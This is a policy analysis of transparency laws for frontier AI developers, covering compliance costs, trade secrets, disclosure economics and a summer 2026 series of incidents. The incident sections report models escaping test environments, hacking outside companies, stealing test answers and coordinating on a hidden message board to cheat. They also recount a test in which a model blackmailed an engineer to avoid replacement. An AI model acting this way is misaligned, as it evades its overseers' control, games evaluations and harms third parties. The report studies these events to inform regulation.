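# Transparency Mandates for AI Developers: Compliance Cost, Confidentiality and the Incentive to Assess Risk

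## What AI developers must report, and the three costs of requiring it

A transparency mandate for AI developers is a law that requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess and manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Such laws are in force in the European Union and California, and will take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The American laws require a company to publish its own approach, follow it, and report certain incidents to a state agency, but they don't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

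Governments ask for reports because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous tasks the model completed in tests, how often the safeguards failed, and what its engineers do with unreleased versions. Regulators and customers can learn something by querying the finished product, but they can't learn most of this information that way. Customers also can't easily reward a careful firm, because to outsiders a model that passed hard tests looks much like one that passed easy tests.

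California's legislature made a version of this argument in the opening findings of its statute, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). It accepted that the major developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. The legislature named no firm and gave no figures, so the finding is better read as a judgment than as evidence. New York's legislature later adopted this finding in nearly the same words.

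### The terms

The three state laws define their terms in almost the same words. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count toward the total. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

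*Catastrophic risk* means, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that a user could have found elsewhere in much the same form. The single-incident requirement narrows the definition a good deal, since a chatbot that harmed a thousand people in separate conversations would probably fall outside it.

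A *safety framework* is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It describes which capabilities would cause concern, how the developer tests for them, and what safeguards it would add if it found them. The statutes call it a "frontier AI framework". A *model report* covers one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The state laws call it a "transparency report", and companies usually call it a "system card" or "model card". Both documents depend on *risk assessment*, the developer's own investigation of what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards suffice. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. A *critical safety incident* is an event of a kind that the statutes require a developer to report to a state agency. The category consists mainly of events in which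 harm has already happened.

### The duties in four jurisdictions

New York's legislature repealed the first text of its law before it took effect and replaced it with a new one, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is usually called by its bill number, SB 315. The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, with fines in European Commission's *Article 101*, and a Code of Practice details one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the nonprofit's website, reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks.

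| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered firms** | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (revenue over $500 million) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
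| **Documents** | Safety framework; model report at release; summaries of risk assessments of internal use, every three months unless the firm sets another reasonable schedule; incident reports | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | As in California, plus a yearly statement of ownership and contacts and a yearly independent audit | Safety framework; model report; incident reports |
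| **Recipient** | The public for frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services for the rest | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General for incidents and audits | The European AI Office; national authorities for some incidents; the public for summaries, where necessary |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
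| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Starting date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

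The state columns are nearly the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a common template, and the differences are mostly in the details. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased models, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. In Illinois, the duty to publish model reports appears to begin in January 2027, because the statute applies the 2028 date to the framework and the audit and gives no later date for model reports. Those reports are supposed to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until a year later.

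The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had only some 5 to 15 providers in mind. They also warned, in the statement that the Future of Life Institute prints above the text, that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years unless the European Commission adjusted the rule. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show by other means that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have nonetheless signed the Code, according to the European Commission.

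A bigger difference is that the EU Code requires developers to disclose much more than the state laws do, but mostly to the AI Office rather than the public. The state laws require developers to publish their main documents online, but the public gets only summaries of the assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the framework and the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. In the model report, developers must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also include every test result that bears on the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public receives a shortened version, and only "if and insofar as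 necessary" to assess or reduce the risk.

The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California the same developer would risk a penalty of $1 million per violation. California's penalties for missing or misleading reports apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic model report and report critical safety incidents.

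### From voluntary frameworks to law

The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required it, though each decided for itself what to include. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the state's present law, SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert group that he convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, issued its California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report's principle was "trust but verify," meaning that developers describe their own practices, since they know them best, and outsiders get the means to check the description. A month later Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, rebuilt SB 53 around transparency. MultiState's *California's New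 AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested at the time that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to do so. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law relies more on trust than on verification, because a developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments but need not hire any. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois came third, on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, which supplies a good part of the verification that California left out.

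### One failed test, three costs

Requiring reports has three costs: the burden of compliance, the exposure of secrets, and the possibility that a developer will assess its risks less thoroughly because it must report what it finds. A single failed safety test can show how each arises.

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model's safeguards against requests for help with a biological weapon. Its testers make 200 attempts to get past the safeguards, and 10 succeed. The model is still inside the company and nobody has been harmed, so the result is not a critical safety incident. The developer fixes the worst weaknesses and plans to release the model in three weeks.

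The compliance burden starts at once. Under SB 53, the developer must publish a model report by the day of release, with a summary of the assessment and its results. The developer has to decide how much of the failed test to include in the summary. A lawyer will want to review the wording, because a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The EU report is longer and has to explain how the testers ran and scored the test and why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer has also assessed the danger from its own staff's use of the model, it must include a summary of that assessment in its next periodic filing to the Office of Emergency Services. The people who ran the test are best able to write all this, but they would otherwise be working on the safeguards.

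Publishing these documents can expose secrets. A full account of the 10 successes would describe the requests that worked, and an attacker could try variants of them on the same model or on a rival's. If the developer has spent a year working out how to find such weaknesses quickly, its testing method could also be a *trade secret*, information that a firm keeps secret and that is commercially valuable because it is secret. A competitor could learn the method from the report for free. The laws therefore permit *redaction*, the removal of passages from a published document, usually with a stated reason. But the passages that would help an attacker or a competitor are often the ones an independent researcher would need to judge whether the test was any good.

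Weaker risk assessment is harder to see because it happens before there is anything to report. The developer's managers know in advance that a bad result will have to appear in some form in the model report, where journalists, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it. Suppose they approve a test of 20 attempts instead of 200. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 200 attempts, it would be less than one in ten thousand. The shorter test is cheaper and may well be lawful, and the developer has a better than one-in-three chance of being able to report truthfully that no attempt succeeded. The developer and everyone who relies on its report then know less about the model than they would have known without the duty to report.

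The wording of the state laws leaves developers some room to avoid assessing risk. Developers must periodically report a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so one that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The laws partly close this gap by requiring a developer to describe in its safety framework how it assesses that risk, and to comply with it. How much this helps depends on how much the developer promises in the framework, and a prudent lawyer might advise it to promise less.

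However, a company that must publish its results may test more carefully to avoid looking negligent beside its competitors. Readers who can see that a rival made 200 attempts will think less of a company that made 20, but a summary can leave out the number of attempts. The EU Code goes further by committing signatories to "state-of-the-art" tests and requiring them to describe to the AI Office how they conducted them. Whether a mandate weakens risk assessment therefore depends a good deal on whether it also governs how thoroughly developers must look for risks.

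### The working parts of a reporting rule

Legislators cannot keep all three costs low, because reducing one often increases another. For example, letting developers redact their reports protects their testing methods, but it creates work for lawyers and makes superficial tests harder to detect. Legislators can, however, adjust a reporting rule piece by piece.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that publishes a failed test invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids. A mandate changes this only for the firms it covers, so the first question is which firms to cover and which can afford to comply. The second is whether a release, a calendar date or an accident triggers a report. The third is what exemptions allow a developer to withhold to protect trade secrets or security.

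Information that is too sensitive to publish may still be safe to share with a few people. *Tiered disclosure* gives different levels of detail to the public, regulators and outside reviewers. California, for example, puts safety frameworks online but exempts the summaries on internal use from public-records requests.

How candid reporting affects a developer's willingness to investigate risks depends on how others may use what it reports. A *use limit* restricts how reported information may be used against the firm that reported it. The EU Code has a weak version in its recitals, where signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A *safe harbor* protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a limited example.

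The last part of a mandate is checking, often by an *outside reviewer*, an independent body that examines a developer's models, evidence or compliance, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Illinois's auditors will be able to read the unredacted versions of what a developer has published. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and to anything else the developer's own employees can access. California's statute provides for neither auditors nor access to models. It protects employees who report dangers or violations, and it leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General.

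## How voluntary disclosure draws scrutiny to the firms that disclose

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that as long as the law lets developers choose whether to report an incident, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. They were writing in July 2026 about a single incident. By the end of September, three more developers had acknowledged incidents, and how they were treated offers a rough check on the claim.

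### Four developers and one testing company

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI (2026) identified the agent as its own on July 21. Two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced to show the most they could do. They got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face's systems to take the test answers. Arnold and Llerena doubted that any state law required OpenAI to report this.

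Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. The earliest dated from April. All three incidents happened in or around a test environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open without either company knowing, and Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were offline. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until they were contacted by Anthropic, which had not yet reached the third. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records in the same way.

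On August 4 OpenAI (2026) added two more cases. One came from Irregular, where an OpenAI model had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. The other came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which models from OpenAI and "another lab" had exceeded the limits of the exercise. OpenAI didn't name the other lab, and for a while some commentators thought that company had escaped notice. But AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, identifies it as Anthropic and attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 17 belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so the counts don't reliably show how often each model misbehaves. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic confirmed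 its model's part on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta's case is less clear because later accounts credit the company with disclosing more than it did. On August 5 The Information, a technology news site, reported from unnamed sources that a Meta model had breached another company. Meta confirmed this later the same day, according to Reuters. In its statement, which appears in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and acknowledged that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The model's name, Muse Spark 1.1, and the detail that it had altered the victim's internal environment came from The Information. Yet in a letter to Meta two days later, a senator treated the name as part of Meta's disclosure, citing only news stories.

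In the most recent case, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during tests by Irregular in May, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs with no such lapse on the public record (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

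| Developer | Whose systems its models broke into | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Hugging Face; in a separate test by Irregular, one real website | Victim's notice, July 16; company statements, July 21 and August 4 |
| **Anthropic** | Three organizations, in tests involving Irregular | Company statement, July 30 |
| **Meta** | One organization, in a test by Irregular | Press report, then company statement, August 5 |
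| **Google** | Three companies, in tests by Irregular | Press report, September |

### How press and lawmakers responded

OpenAI's statement led to headlines such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Within three days, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more detail, and Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as dodging reporters' questions at a round table. Anthropic then received similar coverage under an accurate headline, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026).

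Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). According to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on August 10, and a separate letter with 22 signatures went to Anthropic. The lawmakers asked both companies to publish the logs of the incidents.

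The letter to Anthropic released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) contains 17 numbered questions, several of which were possible only because Anthropic had disclosed fairly specific details. For example, Anthropic had mentioned that one model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and the lawmakers asked how it had tried and how close it had come. Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the effort to make a model's aims match its developer's), partly because the models' written reasoning showed that they believed they were in a simulation. The lawmakers reasonably responded by citing Anthropic's own earlier research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what actually drives its behavior. A company that had published neither the incident report nor the research would not have had to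 answer that point.

Both companies answered, but neither response satisfied Representative Greg Casar, who had led the effort. He called each one "insufficient" in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, September 2, 2026). He complained in particular that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Plaintiffs have also begun to quote AI companies' statements in lawsuits.

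Meta attracted less attention. On August 7 the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a long list of questions, much as the senator had already done with OpenAI and Anthropic, and thanked it for sharing its preliminary findings. But when Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House on August 10 for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, they described only OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, although Meta had confirmed its own five days earlier. They also complained that Anthropic had failed to detect the attacks "for months", which they knew because Anthropic had supplied the dates. None of these letters went to Google, whose three incidents were by then about three months old.

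OpenAI's case is weak evidence of the effect of disclosure, since its models did something more serious than the other companies' models did and the victim had already gone public. Anthropic and Google make a better comparison, because each had models that broke into three organizations during tests involving the same outside company. Anthropic volunteered the fact and spent August answering Congress, while Google had seven more weeks without similar scrutiny. Disclosure may not explain all of that difference, since Anthropic's news arrived when the subject was fresh and the British test then added to it. The episode supports Arnold and Llerena's claim, but it covers only one summer and four companies.

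Google's silence brought it bad publicity once it ended. TechSpot's full headline included the charge that Google "kept it quiet for months". Whether the prospect of such publicity deters a firm from staying silent depends on the odds of discovery. Suppose that prompt disclosure does a firm 100 units of harm through bad publicity, and exposure after a long silence does 150. Silence then does less harm, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. If the victims have noticed nothing, a communications department might reasonably put the chance well below that.

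A firm that has already disclosed an incident can also draw harsher coverage by disclosing more. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. On August 5 its engineers gave a fuller account at a security conference in Las Vegas. As The Philadelphia Inquirer reported it, the models had used a hidden message board to swap ideas for cheating throughout May and June, and staff had dealt with one escape but missed a second until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which outsiders can see only because OpenAI kept talking, and the second drew the harsher coverage. This is how disclosure should work for the public, but it gives the company a reason to stop after its first statement.

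### A blackmail test and a ledger of flaws

Voluntary disclosure drew scrutiny to firms before the incidents of 2026, and it does so for test results as well as accidents. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report, *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*. In one test, the model acted as an office assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company was about to replace it with another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

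TechCrunch reported the result under the headline *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that this had happened to real engineers. The next month Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which they tested models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals' models were no better, and the scenario was as artificial as before. Still, the behavior was evidently not peculiar to Claude, which got the headlines because its developer had run the test and published the result.

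In the other case, Anthropic publicized beneficial work by keeping a public ledger of the software flaws that its AI has found. Critics have used the ledger's figures against the company. They would have no such figures to quote against a rival that found as many flaws but kept no ledger.

### Why silence is not taken as a confession

According to a well-known economic argument, usually called "unraveling", none of this should happen. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that, under certain conditions, firms will disclose even unflattering facts without a law requiring them to.

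Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each developer can either prove its score or keep quiet, but cannot fake it. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, customers infer that the silent ones average 25, so every developer above 25 gains by publishing. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain, and customers assume that any silent developer has the lowest score. If AI worked this way, lawmakers could leave disclosure to the market.

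Ronald Dye found the weak point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The argument assumes that everyone knows the firm has a score. If some firms never took the test, a silent firm may have a bad result or no result at all, and outsiders cannot tell which. Let p be the probability that a developer has a result, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers with results below some threshold t will stay silent. The silent group then contains the developers without results, whose average is ½, and the developers with results below t, whose average is t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average of the silent group:

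t = [(1 − p) · ½ + p · t · (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · t]

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If 75 percent of developers have results, t is one third, so developers with results in the bottom third of the scale can hide among those that never tested. If 96 percent have results, the bottom sixth can still hide. The threshold falls to zero, and the unraveling argument holds in full, only when p reaches 1.

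Voluntary disclosure draws more scrutiny to firms when they disclose incidents than when they disclose scores, because a developer that has had no incidents usually can't prove it. A firm that discloses an incident is certain to have had one, while a silent firm looks less likely to have had one as more of the others disclose theirs. If 40 of 100 firms have had an incident and half of the 40 disclose it, 20 of the 80 silent firms have had one, so a silent firm looks 25 percent likely to have had an incident. If 95 percent of the 40 disclose, only 2 of the 62 silent firms have had one, and the likelihood falls to about 3 percent.

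A mandate that works would produce the second situation, in which outsiders have good reason to think well of a silent firm. But it would also increase the advantage a firm gains by hiding an incident, from 75 percentage points to 97. This stronger incentive to cheat when most firms comply is one reason a reporting rule needs penalties and some means of checking.

Dye's condition holds for AI incidents. Two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know that anyone had broken in, so they could not have exposed the company. A developer may also have nothing to report because it has not looked. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in. A developer that checked a random 1 percent of those runs would have had about a 94 percent chance of missing all six, and could then have truthfully said that it knew of no incident.

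*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse, described the public record in early August as "the confessions of the confessing". On this view, the silence of Google, Meta and others was not evidence either way. That is slightly too strong. In the worked example, a firm's silence lowers the probability that it had an incident from 40 percent to 25 percent, because some of the firms with incidents have disclosed them and left the silent group. But the warning was a good one, because Google had by then had three incidents and outsiders had no way of knowing. The essay also said that an unnamed lab in the British test had avoided embarrassment through anonymity, but AISI had in fact named Anthropic's model.

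When outsiders know that a firm has something to report, they may criticize it for staying silent. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust because it had been late with the safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Critics had also called the first version "minimal", according to Fortune (2025), while the company maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Google had released the model publicly and promised to report on its tests, so readers could treat a missing report as a bad sign, much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. They can't draw the same inference when a testing company hides an incident, because they don't know that there is anything to report.

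Even then, people do not automatically infer that silence means bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this inference with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal or withhold it, and the other had to guess it. The guessers knew that the number existed and that their partners did better when the guess was high. They still guessed too high when their partners said nothing, so partners with low numbers profited by withholding them. Newspaper readers have less information than these players did.

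A careful firm can distinguish itself by publishing how thoroughly it searched as well as what it found. "We reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents" is more informative than "we had three incidents", and a firm that had searched as thoroughly and found none could say so to its advantage. Such claims help only if outsiders can believe them. Anthropic arranged talks with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all of Anthropic's transcripts, and OpenAI also brought in METR. If such reviews became normal, a firm that had never searched would find it harder to pass for one that had searched and found nothing.

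### What the Transparency Index measures

The fullest attempt to compare developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team centered at Stanford University began in 2023. The researchers choose 100 items that a developer could publish about its main model, on subjects from training data to the model's effects after release, and each item earns one point or none. One item covers the software that a developer uses to collect web pages. The Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google the point for naming its crawler and explaining how a website can opt out. The researchers award points for disclosure rather than conduct, so a developer with poor practices can score well by describing them.

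Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100 in the third round of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall came from changes in measurement, since the researchers had replaced many of the items with harder ones and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

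The large developers scored in between, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers conjecture that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. The scores alone can't confirm this, but it fits the events of the following summer. Critics have no particular reason to single out a developer that discloses about as much as its peers, but if it discloses much more than average, they have material on it that they lack on the others.

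A second rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gives some credit for detail. Its assessors praised Anthropic for a comparatively detailed safety framework with commitments to third-party audits. They also observed that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which suggests that concern for reputation alone had not been enough to prompt them. But the assessors found that the frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

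### Whether disclosure pays

An opposing view is that firms disclose because it is good for business, and that they deserve no sympathy. The crudest version is that a frightening incident is an advertisement, because a model that can break into a well-defended firm must be very capable. OpenAI's July statement gives this some support. It described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging other defenders to apply for access to its models. harmoniousdiscourse thought the criticism largely correct, and argued that if disclosure is optional, developers will favor disclosing failures that make them look good over those that reveal ordinary incompetence.

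The summer's events fit that prediction only in part. OpenAI could not freely choose whether to disclose, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Anthropic could, and it published an unflattering account. Its models had got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, after two companies had failed to notice that a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet. However, Meta's and Google's incidents were about as mundane, and both reached the public through reporters. The publicity also brought setbacks. In August OpenAI delayed a new model, Astra, out of concern that hackers could use it, and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests for a time.

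A better argument is that candor earns the trust of customers. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, yet its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in OpenAI's own statement. The Transparency Index offers some broader support, since its three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that buys a model has lawyers and auditors who want to know where the training data came from, and it can buy from another company if the seller won't tell them. The correlation proves little, because small and specialized companies may also have less to hide or less to lose. A buyer who values documents about training data may also react differently to news that the seller's model has hacked three outside parties.

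Disclosure might also give firms influence over the rules. OpenAI promised in August to bring together national AI institutes, outside evaluators and rival developers to improve testing practices. Anthropic went further and asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to practices it had written itself. Such practices may well be adopted in later standards, and the firms that have publicly described their failures have the most detailed material to contribute.

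But firms that had stayed silent were still included in policy talks. Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic when the White House met AI companies on August 4 to discuss a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, according to harmoniousdiscourse. Meta had not yet confirmed its incident, and Google would not confirm its own for another six weeks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that, a month after the meeting, the state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety pact. The legislators cited OpenAI's incident but addressed the whole industry. A developer that expects to keep disclosing therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same duty, and OpenAI's request for a stricter law is at least consistent with that.

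## What reporting costs, and who should bear the duty

Some developers could afford the same reporting duty far more easily than their rivals. The burden depends on which expenses the law causes. A developer that tests its models because it fears releasing a dangerous one will pay for the tests with or without a statute, so the law does not cause that expense.

### What the money buys

Setting up a safety framework is mostly a one-time expense. Managers, engineers and lawyers have to agree on which capabilities would be worrying, how to test for them and what to do about a bad result. Other costs recur. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous loop.

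The assessments are probably the largest cost, since they take specialists, computing time and, for biological risks, outside experts. Writing up the results is cheaper. Legal review of the report for misleading statements and trade secrets may cost as much as writing it. Companies were already struggling with trade secrets seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

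Reporting can reduce the amount of testing a developer does, and its accounts won't show this loss. Suppose a developer releases five models a year and each report occupies four evaluators for three weeks. That takes 60 person-weeks, a little more than one full-time job, which the accounts will record as roughly one salary. But if the developer can't readily hire another evaluator, it also loses about a year of one person's testing.

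The budget below uses invented figures for a developer with several releases a year. It separates the cost of assessing risks from the cost of reporting what the developer already knows.

| Yearly cost caused by the mandate | Firm that starts from nothing | Firm that already tests and publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and updating the framework | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Running assessments | $2,400,000 | $0 |
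| Writing reports and summaries | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal review | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Adapting reports for other jurisdictions | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,000,000** | **$1,100,000** |

Most firms that SB 53 covers are probably closer to the right-hand column. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg Law that they were "basically already doing these things". Senator Scott Wiener's office used the same fact to promote the bill, saying it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Both made these statements before the law took effect. Several developers then published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, so the law probably did cause some extra work.

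Developers also have some control over what they spend, because SB 53 holds each one to its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the law doesn't stop a company from saying in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company with such a framework could comply at very little cost, so low compliance costs under SB 53 may reflect weak commitments by developers.

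### Estimates borrowed from other laws

Several cost estimates used in the debate over AI regulation concern other laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. It also puts the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. The article's example is a hiring tool, which must meet different rules on record-keeping, bias testing and audits in California, Colorado and New York City. A frontier developer can use one set of safety tests everywhere, so the 17 percent figure doesn't apply. If it did, a developer would spend $170 million on compliance for a model that cost $1 billion to develop, enough to employ 425 people at $400,000 each.

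Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's SB 205 will cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output. The Chamber used that law to estimate what comprehensive AI regulation would cost nationwide. SB 205 deals with algorithmic discrimination, which concerns far more businesses than a handful of model developers. The projection also covers effects on the whole economy, which can be many times larger than firms' compliance costs.

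Industry statements are more relevant but vague about amounts. OpenAI said in August 2026 that tighter security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. Those costs came from containing models that had already escaped once, and OpenAI would have incurred them even if no law had required a report. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that mandatory audits would bring "inflexible compliance costs" but gives no figure.

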